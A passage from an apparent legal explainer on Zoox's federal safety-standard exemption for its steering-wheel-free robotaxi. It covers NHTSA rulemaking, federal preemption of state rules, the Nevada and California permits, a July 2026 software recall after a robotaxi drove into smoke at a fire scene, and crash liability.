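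NHTSA has done some of the technical work for the remaining standards. In December 2025 it released the last volume of a research project on how the standards could apply to driverless vehicles. The volume covers 23 standards, and it includes test methods for No. 135 and the difficulties that unusual seating causes for No. 201. This research should help NHTSA write rules that account for facing rows of seats, but it would still have to propose each rule, answer the comments and publish a final version.

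Once a Zoox met every standard, NHTSA would lose the special control over new cars that the exemption gives it. New cars would not need an Operational Authorization, and Zoox would not have to file monthly reports on them. In 2033, the robotaxi from June 2028 would still have to follow its authorization, while an identical car built in 2030 under the new rules would not. Zoox would probably ask NHTSA to modify the exemption to release the older cars from its terms.

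### A standard for the driving itself

On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced separate work on performance requirements for automated driving systems, which it expects to lead to one or more new safety standards. Unlike the amendments above, which would remove requirements for driverless vehicles, these standards would add new ones.

Zoox's exemption covers only parts of the eight standards that NHTSA named, so it would not protect the company from a new one. Suppose NHTSA required an ADS to stop for a child-sized dummy that comes out from behind a parked van. Any robotaxi Zoox built after the effective date would have to pass that test, and if it could not, Zoox would have to improve the software or apply for another exemption. Waymo's converted cars would face the same test. Robotaxis already on the road would not have to pass it, because the standards apply to new vehicles, but NHTSA could add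 a similar requirement to Zoox's authorization.

A federal standard for driving, like any other, would have to be objective enough for manufacturers to check their own vehicles against it. That is much easier for brakes, because anyone with a track can repeat a stop from 100 kilometers an hour, but a car that stops for a test dummy may still fail to stop for a real child in the rain. Developers could also tune their software to a published test without improving its driving elsewhere. Sidley says writing a driving standard is arguably harder than updating the old standards, and that its content and timing are still open.

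NHTSA hopes to get the necessary data from A2SCEND, its consortium with SAE. The agency is also preparing its first technical guidance on automated vehicles since 2017. The guidance will be voluntary, but Sidley expects it to show what NHTSA considers an unreasonable risk, and so to influence investigations and enforcement. It could also influence how the agency judges whether an exemption still serves the public interest.

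The United Nations regulation that the United States voted for on 24 June 2026 takes a broader approach. Its draft included requirements for a company's safety management and for a "safety case", a documented argument, with evidence, that the ADS is safe. A safety case can cover situations that no track test reproduces, but someone has to judge whether the argument is good enough, which is hard to reconcile with self-certification and with the rule that American standards must be objective. Under the 1998 agreement that governs these regulations, a country that votes for one must put it through its own rulemaking process but does not have to adopt it.

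## What Zoox still needs from states and what other federal duties remain

A federal exemption allows Zoox to build its vehicle and use it commercially, but it does not authorize a taxi service in any particular city. Zoox could charge for rides only after it secured state and local approval, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (2026).

Traditionally, NHTSA regulates how manufacturers design and equip vehicles. States license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic laws, require insurance and regulate companies that carry passengers for money. A robotaxi blurs this division because its driver is part of the vehicle. If a Zoox runs a red light, that could be both a traffic violation under state law and a defect for NHTSA to address.

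### What federal law displaces

Under the Safety Act's preemption clause, section 30103(b) of Title 49, a state or city may have its own standard for an aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal safety standard already in effect covers only if the two standards are identical. For example, Nevada could not require passenger cars to stop from 100 kilometers an hour within 60 meters, because federal Standard No. 135 allows 70. The clause makes an exception for vehicles that a government buys for its own use, so a city buying driverless shuttles could require shorter stops.

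The clause overrides differing state rules only on aspects of performance that a federal standard covers. No federal standard covers how an ADS drives, so the clause doesn't stop a state from requiring robotaxis to recognize smoke or keep clear of fire engines. If NHTSA adopted the driving standard it is working on, state rules on anything that standard covered would have to match it. The 2017 House bill that would have raised the limit on exempted vehicles would also have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles, even where no federal standard existed.

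Rules on licensing, insurance, traffic and fares are not standards for a vehicle's performance, so the clause does not affect them. Some of them could still keep a Zoox off the road. New York, for example, has long required drivers to keep at least one hand on the steering mechanism. Zoox could argue that applying such a law to a car with no steering wheel makes it an equipment standard, but as written the law regulates how people drive.

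### State laws that require mirrors, wipers or a steering wheel

State vehicle codes also have their own equipment rules. California's code requires most cars to have at least two mirrors and a windshield wiper. These rules rarely cause trouble for ordinary cars, which already have this equipment to meet the federal standards. But neither the preemption clause nor section 30113, which gives NHTSA its exemption power, specifies whether a state's requirement still applies to a car when NHTSA waives the federal one.

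A state could argue that its law requiring mirrors survives because it is identical to the federal standard, which still applies to everyone else. On this reading, the exemption lifts only the federal ban on noncomplying vehicles. Zoox could reply that the federal rule for its vehicle is now the standard minus the waived portions, so a state law that still requires mirrors is no longer identical to it. Courts also set aside state laws that obstruct a federal purpose, even without an express preemption clause. Zoox has the better argument, because otherwise any state could cancel an exemption by copying the federal standards into its own code.

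The exemption gives Zoox less help against a state law requiring a steering wheel. No federal standard requires one outright, so NHTSA had no such requirement to waive. Zoox would have to argue mainly that the state law obstructs a federal purpose. That argument is still reasonable, since NHTSA approved the vehicle knowing it had no steering wheel.

So far Zoox has dealt with state equipment rules by asking for relief, as it did over California's inspection list. States that want robotaxis have little reason to refuse, and other states can more easily withhold an operating permit than dispute equipment requirements such as mirrors.

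### Nevada

Zoox needed permission from more than one agency in Las Vegas. Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles handles testing on public roads. Electrek reports that the department approved the robotaxi's first driverless tests there, which began on 16 June 2023 on a one-mile loop near Zoox's local headquarters. Companies that test must report traffic incidents to the department within 10 days, according to *Tesla’s robotaxi plans for Nevada move forward with testing permit*.

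The Nevada Transportation Authority regulates passenger service. Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706B* (2026) requires a company to have a permit from the Authority to operate as an "autonomous vehicle network company". Under Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 706B.130* (2021), the permit lets the company use an app or a dispatch center to connect passengers with fully autonomous vehicles.

Zoox applied to serve part of Clark County with no more than 100 vehicles in the first 12 months, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2025). At first it had only interim authority, which covered free rides. In August 2025, a spokeswoman for the Authority told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that Zoox would receive its permit for paid rides once it submitted several outstanding compliance items. But that month's federal demonstration exemption prohibited fares, so the state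 permit alone would not have let Zoox charge passengers.

The Authority later found that Zoox had met the terms of its revised interim approval of June 2025. Its *Order and Permit* canceled an earlier permit, AVNC 001, and replaced it with AVNC 001, Sub 1. Because the state's process was so far along, Zoox could move quickly after the federal grant. On 5 August 2026, the company announced that it would begin charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August, ten days after the exemption took effect.

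Zoox calculates each fare from a base rate and the trip's distance and duration, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026). Riders see the full price before they book, but Zoox declined to give the rates. The same article reported that Zoox's robotaxis had driven more than 3 million miles on public roads, a distance over which average US drivers would have about six police-reported crashes.

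The Authority approved three competitors on 20 August, and their terms give a good idea of what a Nevada permit involves. Tesla, Waymo and Aviari must document vehicle inspections, carry insurance, meet accessibility and nondiscrimination rules, and give first responders a 24-hour emergency contact, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026). They must also submit their rates before offering rides to the public. The announcement describes this as a filing requirement and mentions no limit on prices.

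Each competitor also needs the Authority's approval before it changes its service area or operating parameters. If Zoox's permit contains the same requirement, the company can add a neighborhood in Las Vegas only after the state approves and NHTSA grants a new Operational Authorization.

Nevada also sets its own limits on the number of vehicles. The Authority allowed Tesla up to 5,000 in its first 12 months and Waymo and Aviari 1,000 each. If Zoox's permit kept the 100 vehicles in its application, the state limit would restrict the Las Vegas fleet long before the federal limit of 2,500 did. Tesla's larger allowance doesn't exempt its vehicles from the federal standards. Tesla could use the whole allowance for cars with pedals and mirrors, but Nevada's permission cannot make a Cybercab that lacks them legal under federal law.

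The three competitors may not serve Harry Reid International Airport without further authorization from the Clark County Department of Aviation, even though the airport lies inside their approved area. Zoox began its first airport service in September, offering rides between the airport and the Strip, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026).

### California and other places

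In California, two agencies regulate robotaxis, and each issues separate permits for testing and deployment. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may run driverless vehicles on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry the public and charge for rides. When NHTSA announced the exemption, Zoox still needed a driverless deployment permit from each agency (Alvarez, 2026, *Zoox is cleared to charge for the robotaxi rides*).

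The exemption removes one obstacle to a California deployment permit, because it excuses the vehicle from the federal standards that the state's rules refer to. But California may still refuse the permit for other reasons, such as doubts about how the cars behave in traffic.

Zoox was still giving free rides in San Francisco in September, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026). It could therefore charge for rides in Las Vegas but not in San Francisco, even though it was using the same robotaxi under the same federal exemption. In late November Zoox started driving the vehicle in Santa Monica, carrying employees first and planning a public waitlist afterwards, according to Hall's *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (2026). Neither report establishes that Zoox had obtained the two deployment permits, so its legal position in California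 in December remains unclear.

Waymo was much further ahead. In August the Public Utilities Commission let it expand across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Waymo's converted cars need no federal exemption, so state approval is their main legal hurdle.

| Authority | What it decides | Zoox's known position |
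|---|---|---|
| Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles | Testing on public roads | Driverless tests approved in 2023 |
| Nevada Transportation Authority | Passenger service, including paid rides | Permit AVNC 001, Sub 1; fares announced from 10 August 2026 |
| Clark County Department of Aviation | Access to the Las Vegas airport | Airport service since September 2026 |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Driverless testing and deployment | Deployment permit still needed on 30 July 2026 |
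| California Public Utilities Commission | Passenger service and fares | Deployment permit still needed on 30 July 2026; San Francisco rides free in September |

Zoox named Miami and Austin as the next two cities for public rides, according to Smart Cities Dive. As of March 2026 it was also testing in Atlanta, Dallas, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Seattle and Washington, D.C. A Nevada permit does not apply in any of these places, so Zoox has to satisfy each state's rules separately. NHTSA's authorization must also cover each new area.

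### Federal duties that remain

Outside the waived portions of the eight standards, Zoox has the same federal duties as any other manufacturer. NHTSA reads such waivers narrowly. In a footnote to its *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle*, the agency noted that Nuro's vehicle was exempt from the paragraph limiting how long the backup camera's picture may stay on, but still had to comply with the rest of that section. By the same reasoning, Zoox's robotaxi must still meet the required stopping distances even though it has no brake pedal, unless the grant waives them.

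Zoox also can't remove safety equipment after certifying the vehicle. The Safety Act prohibits manufacturers, among others, from knowingly disabling equipment installed to meet a standard. If passengers complained about a seat belt, Zoox could replace it with another compliant belt but could not disconnect it.

If Zoox concludes that a vehicle breaches a standard that still applies, or has a safety-related defect, it must tell NHTSA, generally within five working days. It must then notify the owners and fix the problem for free. Zoox owns its whole fleet, so it is in effect notifying itself, but the recall still gives NHTSA and the public a record of what went wrong and commits the company to a remedy.

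The duty to fix defects covers a vehicle's performance as well as its parts, and it applies even if no numbered safety standard covers the problem. NHTSA can therefore treat dangerous driving by an automated driving system as a defect, in Waymo's cars as well as Zoox's.

NHTSA can also investigate. In the dispute over Zoox's 2022 certification, it ordered the company to answer questions under oath and later inspected two vehicles. It closed that case in August 2025 but can still open a new one. If an investigation finds a defect and the manufacturer refuses to act, NHTSA can order a recall and go to court to enforce it.

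### The smoke recall

Zoox's July 2026 recall shows how the defect rules apply to driving software. On 20 June, before firefighters had closed the road with cones, an empty robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into thick smoke that hid a fire scene. It tried to steer away, braked suddenly and stopped, according to 新浪汽车's *感知系统缺陷导致车辆冲进火场，亚马逊召回105辆Zoox无人出租车* (2026), a Chinese report that cites CNBC.

Remote staff guided the car as it backed out, and firefighters then closed two of the three lanes, according to 凤凰网's *一头扎进火灾现场 看见浓烟不会躲！亚马逊Zoox 105辆无人车集体召回打补丁* (2026), which relays Carscoops' coverage of the recall. It also describes the filing, which said the software might not recognize heavy smoke near a fire and the car might drive into the area where crews were working. The defect affected all 105 robotaxis, which were running software that Zoox had installed between 23 April and 15 July.

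The remedy was an over-the-air software update that improved how the ADS detects and responds to heavy smoke, including smoke from burning electric vehicles. Zoox used temporary operating measures to keep cars away from fire scenes until the update was ready. It finished updating the fleet on 15 July, 25 days after the incident. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke* (Barmann, 2026) reported the recall two days later.

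Barmann calls the recall voluntary, which is accurate in that NHTSA had not ordered it. But once Zoox decided that the software had a safety defect, the law required the company to report and fix it. Zoox had also issued several software recalls in 2025 because its vehicles crossed lanes or failed to predict how other vehicles and pedestrians would move.

Zoox could make the repair quickly because it manages the fleet centrally. Recalls of privately owned cars can take years because some owners never bring them in. But updating all 105 cars doesn't show that the new software works. Zoox has to test it in many kinds of smoke to find that out, and NHTSA can open a further investigation if it doubts that a remedy is adequate.

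### Liability after a crash

State courts and state law mostly decide who pays when a Zoox injures someone. The exemption doesn't decide this, and the Safety Act preserves the states' role. Under section 30103(e), complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the law that judges develop through cases. Nothing in section 30113 gives an exempted manufacturer more protection than a compliant one.

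A passenger who hits the windshield in a collision might argue that the usual type of glass would have caused a milder injury. Zoox would answer that NHTSA waived part of the glass standard after finding the vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The company might also argue that the lawsuit conflicts with federal law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a missing air bag because the government had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints.

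The passenger could cite *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), in which the Court allowed a suit over a lap belt that the federal standard permitted. The Court reasoned that giving manufacturers a choice of belt was not an important aim of the standard. NHTSA allowed Zoox to use its glass but did not require it, so the passenger's case looks more like *Williamson*. The overall-safety finding would still be useful evidence for Zoox, but a jury could find the glass dangerous even if the vehicle had excellent brakes.

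The finding would help Zoox much less in a case about driving. If the software failed to stop for a pedestrian, the lack of a mirror or brake pedal would probably not matter. Since NHTSA said it had no authority to demand better driving, Zoox would have difficulty presenting the exemption as federal approval of how its cars drive.

The standard a court should use to judge the driving is less clear. A court could ask whether a careful human would have avoided the crash, or whether a better-designed ADS would have. The answers may differ, because an ADS can monitor several directions at once but may misread a scene that any person would understand. The exemption doesn't specify which test applies, and states may choose different ones.

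With many robotaxis, an injured person may have to work out whether the carmaker, the software developer or the fleet operator was at fault. Zoox fills all three roles, which simplifies a claim, although it could still try to recover money from a parts supplier or blame another driver. Passengers, unlike pedestrians, may also have accepted terms in the app that affect how their claims proceed.
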